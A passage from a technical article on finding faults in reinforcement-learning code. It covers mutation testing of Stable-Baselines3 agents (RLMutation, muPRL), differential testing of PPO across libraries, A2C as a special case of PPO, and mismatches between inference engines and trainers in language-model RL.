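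`ReversedPPO` teaches the policy to prefer actions that turned out worse than expected. This is similar to leaving the minus sign out of the loss, except that the clipping rule still limits the damage. For example, if an action has an advantage of 2 and its probability has fallen to half its old value, then r = 0.5. Without the minus sign, the loss is min(2 × 0.5, 2 × 0.8) = 1.0, which still depends on r, so training keeps pushing the probability down. `ReversedPPO` reverses the advantage instead, so the loss is −min(−1.0, −1.6) = 1.6, which no longer depends on r.

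To plant the missing minus sign itself, the user has to copy PPO's whole `train` method and edit one line, because Stable-Baselines3 puts the loss, clipping, early-stopping rule, optimizer step and logging in that method.

### Finding an unknown fault by swapping parts

The same technique works in reverse to find the fault in a customised agent that performs badly. Suppose the agent differs from stock PPO in four ways: a new network, a different optimizer, a rewritten `train` method and a wrapper that rescales rewards. The engineer trains the stock agent, the custom agent, and four versions of the custom agent, each with one of these changes undone. With ten seeds each, that is 60 runs. If restoring the stock optimizer brings the return back to normal, the fault probably involves the optimizer.

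Overriding one method at a time can fail when two faults interact. Suppose a bug makes the loss eight times too large, and somebody who noticed unstable training cut the learning rate to an eighth. With plain SGD and no gradient clipping, the two errors cancel. Correcting the loss alone makes learning eight times too slow, and restoring the learning rate alone makes it eight times too fast, so each repair appears to make training worse. Testing every combination of four parts would reveal the interaction, but it takes 16 versions, or 160 runs with ten seeds each.

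Adding the custom parts to the stock agent one at a time also helps, because it finds faults that do harm by themselves. Putting stock parts back into the custom agent finds faults whose removal is enough to fix the agent. If the two searches identify different parts, there is probably more than one fault.

Each swap has to change only one thing. Elana Simon's switch to 64-bit numbers misled her for a while because it also moved her program off the Apple GPU.

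### RLMutation

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. An engineer plants a small known fault in a program to create a mutant, then runs the tests. A test kills the mutant if it distinguishes it from the original program, and a mutant that survives every test reveals a gap in the tests. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to SB3 version 1.6.2 with a framework called RLMutation.

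They planted most of their faults by overriding SB3's code, reasoning that changing only the relevant part would introduce fewer unintended errors. They defined 11 mutation operators, which are recipes for making a mutant:

| Where the fault sits | Operator | What the mutant does |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Reward noise | Adds random noise to each reward |
| Environment | Mangled | Returns a next state and a reward that have nothing to do with each other |
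| Environment | Random | Returns a matching state and reward that have nothing to do with the agent's action |
| Environment | Repeat | Returns the previous state and reward again |
| Agent | No discount factor | Counts distant rewards as much as immediate ones |
| Agent | No reverse | Adds up an episode's rewards in the wrong order |
| Agent | Missing state update | Keeps showing the agent the same state |
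| Agent | Missing terminal state | Does not record that an episode ended |
| Agent | Incorrect loss function | Trains with a wrong formula |
| Policy | Activation change | Replaces the default activation with ReLU or sigmoid |
| Policy | Optimizer change | Replaces the default optimizer with SGD at the same learning rate |

They trained PPO, A2C and DQN on CartPole and on LunarLander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. They trained 20 agents with different seeds for every combination of task, algorithm and mutant, plus 20 healthy agents for each combination of task and algorithm, for a total of 1,480 agents. The environment faults applied at every training step.

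### Three ways to decide that a mutant is dead

Two healthy agents with different seeds also behave differently, so Tambon and colleagues compared three rules for deciding when a difference counts.

The ratio test pairs each mutated agent with a healthy one and divides the mutant's average return by the healthy agent's. It kills the mutant if the ratio is below 0.9 in at least 80% of pairs (16 out of 20). Lu, Sun and Sun, who proposed the ratio, used a threshold of 0.8 and one pair. One passage of the RLMutation paper inverts the ratio, but the definition and the results table both divide the mutant's return by the healthy agent's.

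The reward test compares the 20 mutated returns with the 20 healthy ones. It kills the mutant if the p-value is below 0.05, the difference is at least half a standard deviation (Cohen's d ≥ 0.5) and the statistical power is at least 0.8. With 20 agents on each side, the power requirement is by far the strictest. If power is computed from the observed difference, the groups have to be about 0.9 standard deviations apart. On LunarLander, that is about 15 points for PPO, 51 for A2C and 76 for DQN, if the mutated agents vary as much as the healthy ones.

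The distance test measures how far apart two sets of returns are with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of agents whose return falls in bin i. The paper's printed formula leaves out the square roots of pᵢ and qᵢ. The test repeatedly draws ten agents from a group of 20 and computes distances among healthy samples and between healthy and mutated ones. It then applies the same statistical test to the two sets of distances.

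The table shows the average return of the healthy agents, with the standard deviation, and how many mutants each test killed.

| Task and algorithm | Healthy return | Mutants | Ratio test | Reward test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | 500 ± 0 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| CartPole, A2C | 500 ± 0 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| CartPole, DQN | 414 ± 143 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 262 ± 16 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
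| LunarLander, A2C | 141 ± 56 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 155 ± 84 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | | 68 | 44 | 49 | 57 |

So the same trained agents yield 44, 49 or 57 dead mutants, depending on the rule. According to the paper's text, the reward test killed more mutants than the ratio test everywhere except for DQN on LunarLander, but its table shows ties for DQN on CartPole and PPO on LunarLander.

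A test is not better just because it kills more mutants. In CartPole, every healthy PPO and A2C agent reached the maximum of 500, so the distance between healthy samples is always zero. If one of the 20 mutated agents falls short and its score lands in a separate bin, about half of the samples of ten will include it, and each of those will have a distance of about 0.23 from the healthy sample. The distance test can therefore kill a mutant because of one bad run. Drawing more samples from the same 20 agents makes the result look more certain but adds no evidence. Tambon and colleagues do not report how often each rule would kill a second group of healthy agents, which readers need to know to choose between the rules.

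### What a wrong activation and SGD did

The table shows which tests killed each activation or optimizer mutant. The percentage is the share of pairs in which the mutant earned less than 90% of the healthy agent's return.

| Task and algorithm | ReLU for tanh | Sigmoid for the default | SGD for the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | distance only (5%) | reward, distance (25%) | all three (100%) |
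| CartPole, A2C | all three (100%) | reward, distance (20%) | all three (100%) |
| CartPole, DQN | ReLU is the default | all three (80%) | all three (100%) |
| LunarLander, PPO | none (5%) | all three (95%) | all three (100%) |
| LunarLander, A2C | reward, distance (20%) | none (60%) | all three (100%) |
| LunarLander, DQN | ReLU is the default | ratio, distance (80%) | all three (95%) |

All three tests detected the switch to SGD in every setting. SGD replaced Adam in PPO and DQN, and it replaced RMSprop, the default in Stable-Baselines3's A2C (*Source code for stable_baselines3.a2c.a2c*). The result applies only to SGD at a learning rate chosen for another optimizer, which makes its steps far too short.

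The 95% for DQN on LunarLander probably reflects a flaw in the ratio test. Five other severe mutants have exactly the same figure there, which suggests that the same healthy agent is the exception each time. If that agent had a return of −50 and a mutant had −400, the ratio would be 8, and the test would count the mutant as better.

The effect of ReLU depended on both the algorithm and the task. No test detected it in PPO on LunarLander, but in A2C on CartPole it lowered the return in all 20 pairs. The paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is that PPO's clipping rule limits how far a badly suited network can move the policy in one round, while A2C has no such limit. The settings had also been tuned for SB3's defaults, including tanh.

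ReLU may have improved A2C on LunarLander. If the healthy agents' returns are roughly normal with a mean of 141 and a standard deviation of 56, one healthy agent's return falls below 90% of another's in about 43% of pairs. The ReLU agents' returns fell below 90% of a healthy agent's in only 20% of pairs, but the reward test still found a clear difference between the groups. The most likely explanation is that the ReLU agents scored higher, perhaps around 190. A killed mutant therefore behaves differently from the healthy agents, but not necessarily worse.

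Some verdicts were close. For DQN on LunarLander, the ratio test killed the sigmoid mutant with 16 pairs out of 20, exactly the threshold, so one more lucky agent would have reversed the verdict. The reward test did not kill the mutant.

The paper also says that CartPole seems less sensitive than LunarLander to a changed activation or a missing terminal state, but its tables mostly show the opposite. The distance test detected ReLU in PPO on CartPole but not on LunarLander. Two tests detected sigmoid in A2C on CartPole, and none did on LunarLander. CartPole's lower noise would explain this, since almost any change is visible against 20 healthy agents with identical scores.

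### Faults that show only in a changed environment

RLMutation also tested the trained agents in altered versions of their tasks. For CartPole, Tambon and colleagues changed the masses of the cart and the pole, and for LunarLander, they changed the gravity and the power of the side engines. They used a binary search to find values just short of those at which the healthy agents' returns would differ statistically from their returns in the original task.

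Some faults that had gone undetected in the original task then appeared. All three tests had missed ReLU in PPO on LunarLander, but the reward test detected it in four of eight altered environments. It did so when gravity was weaker than in the original, but not when it was stronger. Near the original gravity, the test detected the fault only when the side engines were stronger. The ReLU agents had learned to land as well as the tanh agents under the training conditions, but had evidently learned to behave differently under others.

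The tests killed six mutants in every altered environment: SGD, the wrong loss, the missing state update, the wrong reward order and the two faults that scramble states and rewards. The researchers regarded these six as trivial because any test would find them. The text gives the number as five but lists all six. The table's totals for PPO on LunarLander under the distance test are also inconsistent, with six of eight environments for some mutants and six of six for others, so the exact counts for that setting are unreliable.

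They then combined pairs of the less obvious faults and trained new agents with both. Fewer environments killed the pair than killed at least one of its two faults in 6 of 12 cases with the reward test and in 16 of 23 with the distance test. So two faults together were often harder to notice than the same faults apart, which is another reason not to rely on restoring one part at a time.

### Keeping the probability instead of the verdict

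Choosing a rule for when a mutant counts as killed is a wider problem in mutation testing of neural networks. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) lists four definitions in use. One, the group comparison behind RLMutation's reward test, came from DeepCrime, a mutation-testing tool for supervised learning. A second kills a mutant if it misclassifies any input that the original network classifies correctly. A third makes the same comparison separately for each class, and the loosest needs only one input on which the outputs differ. If the researcher retrains the network, a healthy copy could be killed under any of the last three definitions, because no two training runs produce quite the same network.

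*Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) keeps more of the information. It trains each faulty or mutated model n times and records, for each test input, the share of those models that the input kills:

KP(t) = (1/n) · Σ KIᵢ(t)

Here KIᵢ(t) is 1 if input t kills model i and 0 otherwise. An input that kills 11 out of 20 retrained models gets 0.55 and one that kills all 20 gets 1, whereas a yes-or-no rule might count both inputs as kills or only the second. The measure applies to real faults as well as planted ones, so a researcher can check whether the same inputs expose both. RLMutation's percentages in the table above are a rough equivalent for reinforcement learning and are more informative than its ticks and crosses. They still need a baseline, because even pairs of healthy A2C agents score 43%.

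### Which faults count as reinforcement-learning faults

Planted faults are useful only if they resemble mistakes people make, so researchers derive them from catalogues of real bugs. The earliest catalogue for deep reinforcement learning is *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), for which Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues examined 329 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers and 432 closed GitHub issues about the frameworks OpenAI Gym, Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce.

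The researchers left out bugs in the frameworks themselves, ordinary programming errors and cases whose cause was unclear. They sorted the remaining 27 of the 761 items into 11 types of fault, which they checked in a survey of 19 developers and researchers. In one example, a DQN agent for CartPole always took the action with the highest estimated value, so it never explored and got stuck at a low reward. The accepted answer added random actions with a probability that started at 1 and halved every 30 episodes.

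RLMutation took its agent-level faults largely from this catalogue, which has an average of about 2.5 real cases per fault type. It took its activation and optimizer changes from DeepCrime, so the evidence that people make those mistakes comes from supervised learning.

muPRL, a mutation-testing tool from 2024, started from a much larger collection. Its developers went through 2,787 posts, arrived at 48 types of fault, derived 15 mutation operators and implemented eight of them. They tested DQN, PPO and two algorithms for continuous actions, SAC and TQC, a variant of SAC. They left out faults that could occur in any deep-learning program, so a wrong activation counts as a reinforcement-learning fault in RLMutation and not in muPRL.

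The better choice depends on the purpose. muPRL is meant to measure how good a set of test scenarios is, so its mutants should survive weak tests and die under strong ones. If strong tests kill a mutant in nine cases out of ten and weak tests in three, the mutant distinguishes the two sets. The SGD mutant dies under both, so it does not. The muPRL paper reports that the tool was substantially more sensitive to test quality than RLMutation, and attributes much of the gain to fault types that earlier catalogues lacked. This fits RLMutation's finding that six of its 12 mutants died in every environment.

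Studying how a mistyped setting affects an agent still requires the generic faults. RLMutation's results are good evidence for including them, because the same switch to ReLU ruined A2C on CartPole but apparently did not harm PPO on LunarLander.

Neither tool covers every place where a fault can enter. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, applies RLMutation's method to the values that pass between the environment and the training code.

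### How far an override isolates a change

An override can isolate only what the base class puts in a separate method. SB3 has a small method for building the hidden layers, so a new activation is easy to isolate. PPO's clipping rule, value loss and early-stopping check have no methods of their own, so changing just one of them requires replacing all of `train`.

An apparently single swap may change more than one setting. Replacing Adam with AdamW in SB3's PPO, for example, also changes the default weight decay and epsilon, so a user who wants to isolate the decay rule has to set both explicitly. SB3 also scales the initial weights of the hidden layers by √2, the usual factor for ReLU, whatever the activation. A researcher designing a sigmoid network would probably choose a different factor, so the sigmoid mutants show the effect of an accidental swap rather than the best performance sigmoid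 can reach.

An override can affect code it does not touch by using up random numbers. If `_build_mlp_extractor` creates one extra layer, the program draws that layer's starting weights from the same random sequence as everything else. The output layers then start from different weights and the agent samples different actions, even though the seed and the rest of the code are the same. Part of any difference between runs with and without the extra layer is therefore equivalent to a change of seed, and only a comparison across many seeds can separate it from the effect of the layer.

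RLMutation's faults are also cruder than many real ones. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that a sensor that fails at every step is unrealistic, but say they chose this so that the results would not depend on which steps were affected. Their two tasks are small, with short lists of numbers as observations and a handful of actions. They trained PPO and A2C on a single copy of the environment because parallel copies conflicted with their method of planting faults, and used more steps to compensate. muPRL adds tasks with continuous actions, but these are simulations too. It is still unclear how a wrong activation would affect a large agent that trains for weeks.

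Planted faults can also be implemented incorrectly. The mutant without a discount factor should have set DQN's target to the reward plus the estimated future reward, or to the reward alone at the end of an episode. The team's code had this condition reversed. With a reward of 1 and an estimated future reward of 50, the mutant used a target of 1 instead of 51 in the middle of an episode, and 51 instead of 1 at the end. The run raised no error, and all three tests killed the mutant, as the researchers would have expected from a serious fault. They corrected the code in 2023 and trained new agents. On CartPole, the share of pairs in which the mutant did clearly worse fell from 100% to 55%, so the ratio test no longer killed it.

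## How libraries that implement the same algorithm produce different agents

RLMutation's developers knew what each mutant changed, but usually nobody has listed the differences between two libraries' versions of PPO. A user who switches libraries can therefore get a different agent even with the same settings.

### Where PPO's gains came from

PPO's predecessor, TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), explicitly limits how far each update may move the action probabilities. PPO replaced that limit with a clipping rule, which many researchers credited for its higher returns. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the original PPO code in OpenAI's Baselines library and found nine additions that the PPO paper left out or barely described, including reward scaling, orthogonal starting weights, a learning rate that falls during training,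 and tanh activations. The TRPO code that people compared with PPO lacked these additions.

The researchers then trained both algorithms with and without the additions, using at least 80 agents for each average:

| Algorithm | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
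| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

PPO with its usual additions scores 18% higher than plain TRPO on Walker2d, 23% higher on Hopper and 38% higher on Humanoid. When neither has the additions, PPO scores 2% lower on Walker2d, 5% higher on Hopper and 15% higher on Humanoid. When both have them, TRPO scores much higher than PPO on Humanoid. The additions therefore explain most of PPO's gain, but not all of it. Clipping still seems to help on Walker2d, where full PPO clearly outscores the version without clipping. The comparison slightly favours TRPO and unclipped PPO, because the researchers searched for the best set of additions for those two but gave standard PPO the set from Baselines.

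Baselines itself changed over time. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) traced its revisions and collected scores on the Atari game Breakout of 275 from the original paper, 114 from the library's 2018 benchmark and 409 from the final version, dated January 2020. The scores were measured separately, so other settings may explain part of the gap, but "the original implementation" could refer to any of several versions of the code.

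Some of the 37 details would be hard to guess from the paper. The code sets Adam's epsilon to 0.00001, a value that the paper does not mention and the user cannot configure. The number of environment copies defaults to the number of processors in the computer. With 128 steps per copy, a machine with 8 processors would train on batches of 1,024 steps and a machine with 32 on batches of 4,096, so the same command could train different agents on different computers.

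### Differential testing when training is random

Differential testing means giving the same input to two implementations that should agree and investigating any disagreement. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, by Rajdeep Hundal and colleagues, applied it to whole reinforcement-learning libraries. To show why this matters, the researchers first identified 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that had treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent.

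They took PPO from five libraries (Baselines, SB3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou), gave each the settings of the original, and trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games. That makes 1,400 agents and took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. To put the games on one scale, they converted each agent's average score over its last 100 training episodes:

normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

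A score above 1 is superhuman. If random play earns 10 points, a professional tester 110 and the agent 160, the agent's score is 1.5.

Ordinary differential testing compares two outputs directly, but here the same library produces a different agent each time it trains one. The researchers handled this in three ways.

- They estimated the uncertainty of each library's overall results by resampling. For each game, a program draws five scores at random from the library's five, allowing repeats, and then computes a summary over all 56 games, such as the share of superhuman agents. Repeating this many times shows how much the summary could vary.
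- They computed the probability that one library beats another. In each game, they compared all 25 pairs of agents, counted a tie as half a win, and averaged the results over the games. They called a library better only if the whole 95% interval lay above 0.5 and its upper end exceeded 0.75.
- They ran an analysis of variance on each game, which checks whether the libraries' averages differ by more than the spread among agents from the same library would lead one to expect.

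SB3, CleanRL and Baselines reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%. The top three were indistinguishable in the pairwise comparison, but the game-by-game analysis showed differences among them in nine games. An average over 56 games hides such differences when one library is ahead in some games and behind in others. The researchers also report that the subsets proposed as less compute-intensive substitutes for the full Atari suite would have missed the differences in six of those nine games.

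### Tracing causes one difference at a time

To find out why the top three libraries gave different results, the researchers read the source code, removed one difference at a time and trained again. They first suspected episode length. SB3 and CleanRL stop an Atari game after 108,000 frames, while Baselines used an older version of the game interface with a higher limit. The table gives average scores before and after the researchers set the Baselines limit to 108,000. The last two columns give the p-value for a difference among the three libraries.

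| Game | SB3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, 108,000 frames | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | < 0.0001 | 0.092 |
| ChopperCommand | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| DoubleDunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | < 0.0001 | 0.107 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | 0.0003 | 0.036 |
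| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | 0.009 | 0.996 |
| VideoPinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

The frame limit explained the differences in Atlantis, DoubleDunk and Tennis. It may have changed the scores more than the agents' skill, since a longer limit gives an agent that survives in Atlantis more time to collect points and one that is losing at Tennis more time to concede them.

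Two other differences between the libraries did not explain their disagreements. Baselines clips large gradients with a TensorFlow function, while the other two use a PyTorch one. Switching gradient clipping off in all three libraries left the disagreements in place, which is unsurprising because the formulas differ only by a tiny constant in the denominator. Baselines also averages gradients across processes, but switching that off made no difference either.

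Six games remained unexplained, but some of them may be chance. Testing 56 games at the 5% level should produce about three false alarms even if the libraries are identical. hexonfox (2024) posted the results to CleanRL's developers in *Possible inconsistencies with the PPO implementation*, and a commenter asked whether random seeds could be responsible. hexonfox replied that seeds would probably have affected more than six games, but six is only about twice the number expected by chance. At a stricter threshold of 0.05/56, or about 0.0009, only ChopperCommand still differs after the frame-limit fix. That difference is clearly real, because Baselines scores about a sixth of what the other libraries do.

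SB3's and CleanRL's developers suggested two further causes, both of them ways in which SB3 differs from CleanRL and Baselines. One is how the libraries handle time limits. When an episode ends only because time has run out, SB3's PPO adds the reward the agent could still have expected, while CleanRL and Baselines treat the cut-off as a real ending. If the last reward is 1 and the discounted future reward is 99, SB3 trains towards 100 and the others towards 1.

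The other cause is the clipping of value estimates, which keeps a new estimate of future reward close to the old one. Suppose the old estimate was 1.0, the correct value is 2.0, the clipping range is 0.1, and an update has wrongly lowered the estimate to 0.5. CleanRL uses the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors, here the unclipped one, so training raises the estimate again. SB3 uses only the clipped error, which no longer depends on the new estimate, so training does not correct the estimate.

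SB3 differs most from the other two libraries in Gopher, Krull, Robotank and Zaxxon, which fits both suggestions. Neither suggestion can explain ChopperCommand, where Baselines differs most. Hundal and colleagues do not report rerunning the experiments with either difference removed.

### The two low-scoring libraries

Hundal and colleagues concentrated on the top three because they suspected critical bugs in RLlib and Tianshou, but they report that Tianshou's maintainers eventually confirmed that a misleading code example in their repository had caused the discrepancy in Tianshou's results. In *Unable to replicate original PPO performance* (2024), rajfly reported that Tianshou's PPO had learned well in only about five of the 56 games. A maintainer conceded that the library's small automated performance tests "were not enough to catch this". He added that PPO trained normally on simulated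 robots, where it uses the same code apart from the action distribution, and suspected a problem specific to Atari. rajfly had started from the library's Atari example script and modified it to match Baselines.

Tianshou's earlier published results support that explanation. The ICLR Blog Track article collected Tianshou scores of about 400 on Breakout and about 20 on Pong, level with the best libraries. Its PPO could therefore play Atari in at least one version and configuration. The figure of under 15% measures a program that a careful user built from the library's example, so it is weak evidence about the algorithm code.

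The problem with RLlib is still unresolved. A post titled *Unable to replicate original PPO performance* describes it on the forum of Ray, the project that includes RLlib. According to the post, RLlib averaged about −20 on Pong, close to the worst possible score, and 300 on Alien, while the other libraries averaged about 20 and 1,000. RLlib's developers had not acknowledged the problem when the study appeared, although they did confirm an inconsistency in their SAC implementation that the same team had reported.

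The posted configuration contains a plausible cause. It sets `vf_clip_param` to 0.1, to match the range within which Baselines lets a value estimate move, but in RLlib's PPO code of that period the setting caps the squared error of the estimate. Any estimate that is off by more than about 0.32 then produces no gradient, so the value network would stop learning from its largest errors. For comparison, a single lost point in Pong is worth 1. Rerunning a few games with a higher cap would show how much of the gap this explains.

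### Two published conclusions that changed

Differences between libraries can also change the conclusion of a study. In 2017, Islam and colleagues tested several settings of DDPG on HalfCheetah and recommended the best value for each. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of those experiments with SB3's DDPG, training five agents for each value.

| Setting | Published conclusion | Result with SB3's DDPG |
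|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 400 and 300 neurons are best | Level with 100 and 100; both beat 100, 50 and 25 |
| Reward scale | No scaling is best | No value beats another |
| Batch size | 128 is best | 128 is best |

Two of the three conclusions changed, both from a clear winner to a tie. With only five agents per value, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. The researchers also compared their runs with the published scores, so seeds and software versions may have contributed along with the change of library. The experiment shows that the published advice on network size and reward scale does not transfer reliably, which is a problem for the many papers that relied on it, but it cannot show that the DDPG code alone was responsible for the changes.

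### Two algorithms, one agent

Conversely, two algorithms with different names and formulas can train exactly the same agent, as Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) showed in *A2C is a special case of PPO*.

A2C's policy loss is −mean(A · log π(a|s)), with no ratio and no clipping. If PPO makes only one update per batch, r is still 1 for every action, so clipping does nothing. Take an action with an advantage of 2 and a probability of 0.25. PPO's loss is −2 and A2C's is 2.77, but the optimizer uses only the slope:

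PPO: d(−A · π/π_old)/dπ = −A/π_old = −2/0.25 = −8

A2C: d(−A · log π)/dπ = −A/π = −2/0.25 = −8

The weights therefore receive the same gradient. To get the same agent from SB3, the researchers also had to match the remaining settings:

| Setting | SB3's PPO default | Value that reproduces A2C |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam | RMSprop, with α = 0.99 and epsilon = 0.00001 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
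| Steps per batch | 2,048 | 5 |
| λ, the weight on observed rewards in the advantage | 0.95 | 1 |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 1 |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 5, the whole batch |
| Advantage normalisation | on | off |

Value clipping also has to be off, as it is by default in SB3. They trained both algorithms on CartPole with the same seed for 3,000 steps, or 600 weight updates, and printed the sum of each of the network's 12 weight arrays. All 12 sums agreed to four decimal places. Two of them could hardly have differed, because with two actions, every update to the last policy layer raises one action's weights by as much as it lowers the other's, which leaves those sums unchanged. The other ten are strong evidence, because a different optimizer or an extra random draw would soon have made the two runs diverge.

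Exact agreement between two programs shows that they performed the same calculation on that run, including the optimizer and defaults. Similar scores are much weaker evidence of this. RLMutation's ReLU and tanh versions of PPO scored nearly the same on CartPole, although they were different networks.

Exact agreement between PPO and A2C does not show that the calculation is right. The two share SB3's code for collecting experience and building networks, so a mistake there would affect both equally. The CartPole run also did not use the code for images or continuous actions. Separate libraries rarely agree exactly, because they draw random numbers in different orders and may run on different numerical software. Exact comparison is more practical between versions of one library. Tianshou's release notes for version 1.2.0 describe tests that check whether training still gives identical results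 after developers change the code. Such tests catch accidental changes but do not detect faults that were already there.

Huang and colleagues point out that older papers comparing PPO with A2C were in effect comparing two sets of PPO settings.

### Faults or design choices

Libraries have different aims, so some of their differences are deliberate, and a user who tunes each library properly may get good agents from all of them. *How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared PPO, TD3 and SAC in SB3, CleanRL and TorchRL on eight simulated-robot tasks, with five seeds for each combination. It found that many of the differences in the code were meant to stabilise training, though some were incorrect. When all three libraries used the same settings, some agents still differed significantly, but the ranking of the three algorithms mostly stayed the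 same.

The same setting can mean different things in different libraries, which makes tuning harder. Janssens called matching settings error-prone. TD3 and SAC, for example, keep a slowly changing copy of a network and blend in a little of the current weights at each update. In SB3, the setting for this blend is the share of new weights, such as 0.005, whereas in TorchRL it is the share of old weights, such as 0.995. Using SB3's 0.005 in TorchRL would replace almost the entire copy at every update without raising an error.

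A deliberate choice can still be wrong. The ICLR Blog Track article says that PPO should estimate the remaining reward when time runs out, but deliberately omits this step to reproduce Baselines. The omission is right for replicating old results but a fault if the goal is the best agent. Even then, it may not lower the score. Janssens found that CleanRL's PPO, which has the same omission, beat the other two libraries on a task with time limits. He suspected the omission was the reason but did not test it separately.

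Writing "PPO" and listing the settings does not fully describe the algorithm used in a paper. Naming the library and version as well at least shows readers where to look for the missing details. Leaving these out matters most when researchers use each library's default settings, as many do. In about half of Janssens's comparisons using defaults, the ranking of PPO, TD3 and SAC arguably changed between libraries.

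## When the code that generates an agent's actions and the code that trains it disagree

Reinforcement learning for language models often runs two programs on the same weights. An inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates answers to a batch of prompts. A separate trainer, such as PyTorch's FSDP or NVIDIA's Megatron, then recomputes the probability of every token in those answers, updates the weights and sends them back to the engine.

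SB3 uses the same network code to choose actions and to train, so the two sets of probabilities agree almost exactly. When separately written programs do these two jobs, their probabilities agree less well, and the trainer updates one policy with data from a slightly different one. Training that was meant to be on-policy, with the agent learning only from its current policy's behaviour, becomes off-policy. Nothing raises an error, because both programs return valid probabilities.

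Yao, Liu and colleagues described this training-inference mismatch in an August 2025 post. They ran Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-32B with both vLLM and FSDP and found that some tokens had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The routines that run on graphics processors, called kernels, split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on how many requests they process together.

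Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) measured the effect inside a single engine. Researchers sent the same question about Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the batch size varied. With kernels that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also change a model's answers.

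Besides using different batch sizes, the engine produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole answer at once. vLLM also merges the activation function SiLU with neighbouring layers into one fast operation, which can round differently from separate steps. A fault in only one of the programs, such as Gemma's mix-up of two GELU formulas, would add to these rounding differences.

The amount of rounding depends on the number format. Most language models train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but stores few digits. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, an older 16-bit format, so BF16 rounds 1.003 to 1 and FP16 rounds it to 1.0029. FP16 stores more digits but has a smaller range, and values above about 65,500 overflow.

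Mixture-of-experts models are even more sensitive. In each layer, a router scores many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts nearly tie for the last place, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and that changes the input to every later layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that rounding alone explained the many small errors in such a model, while the rare large errors grew with the number of layers in which the two programs chose different experts.

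### How small differences compound

The importance ratio measures the disagreement on one token:

k = (trainer's probability) / (engine's probability)

Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.4. In 1,000 tries, the engine produces the token about 500 times, while the trainer's policy would produce it about 400 times. Multiplying each occurrence's gradient by the ratio k = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 restores the right total. For a whole answer, the ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so errors multiply. The table shows the ratio for answers in which every token is off by 0.1%.

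| Length of the answer | All errors in the same direction | Errors in random directions, typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 1.65 | 1.02 |
| 2,000 tokens | 7.4 | 1.05 |
| 8,000 tokens | about 3,000 | 1.09 |

In the worst case, when all the errors point the same way, the trainer would compute a probability about seven times too high for a 2,000-token answer. Errors in random directions mostly cancel, and real errors lie somewhere in between.

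A few tokens whose probabilities differ greatly between sampling and training can do more harm than thousands with small differences. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traced collapses in training to sequences with a few such tokens, or even one. The sampling program gave such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave it about 0.01, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the sequence differed by only about 0.001. That one token multiplies the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's for the whole answer by about 0.025.

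### What the mismatch does to training

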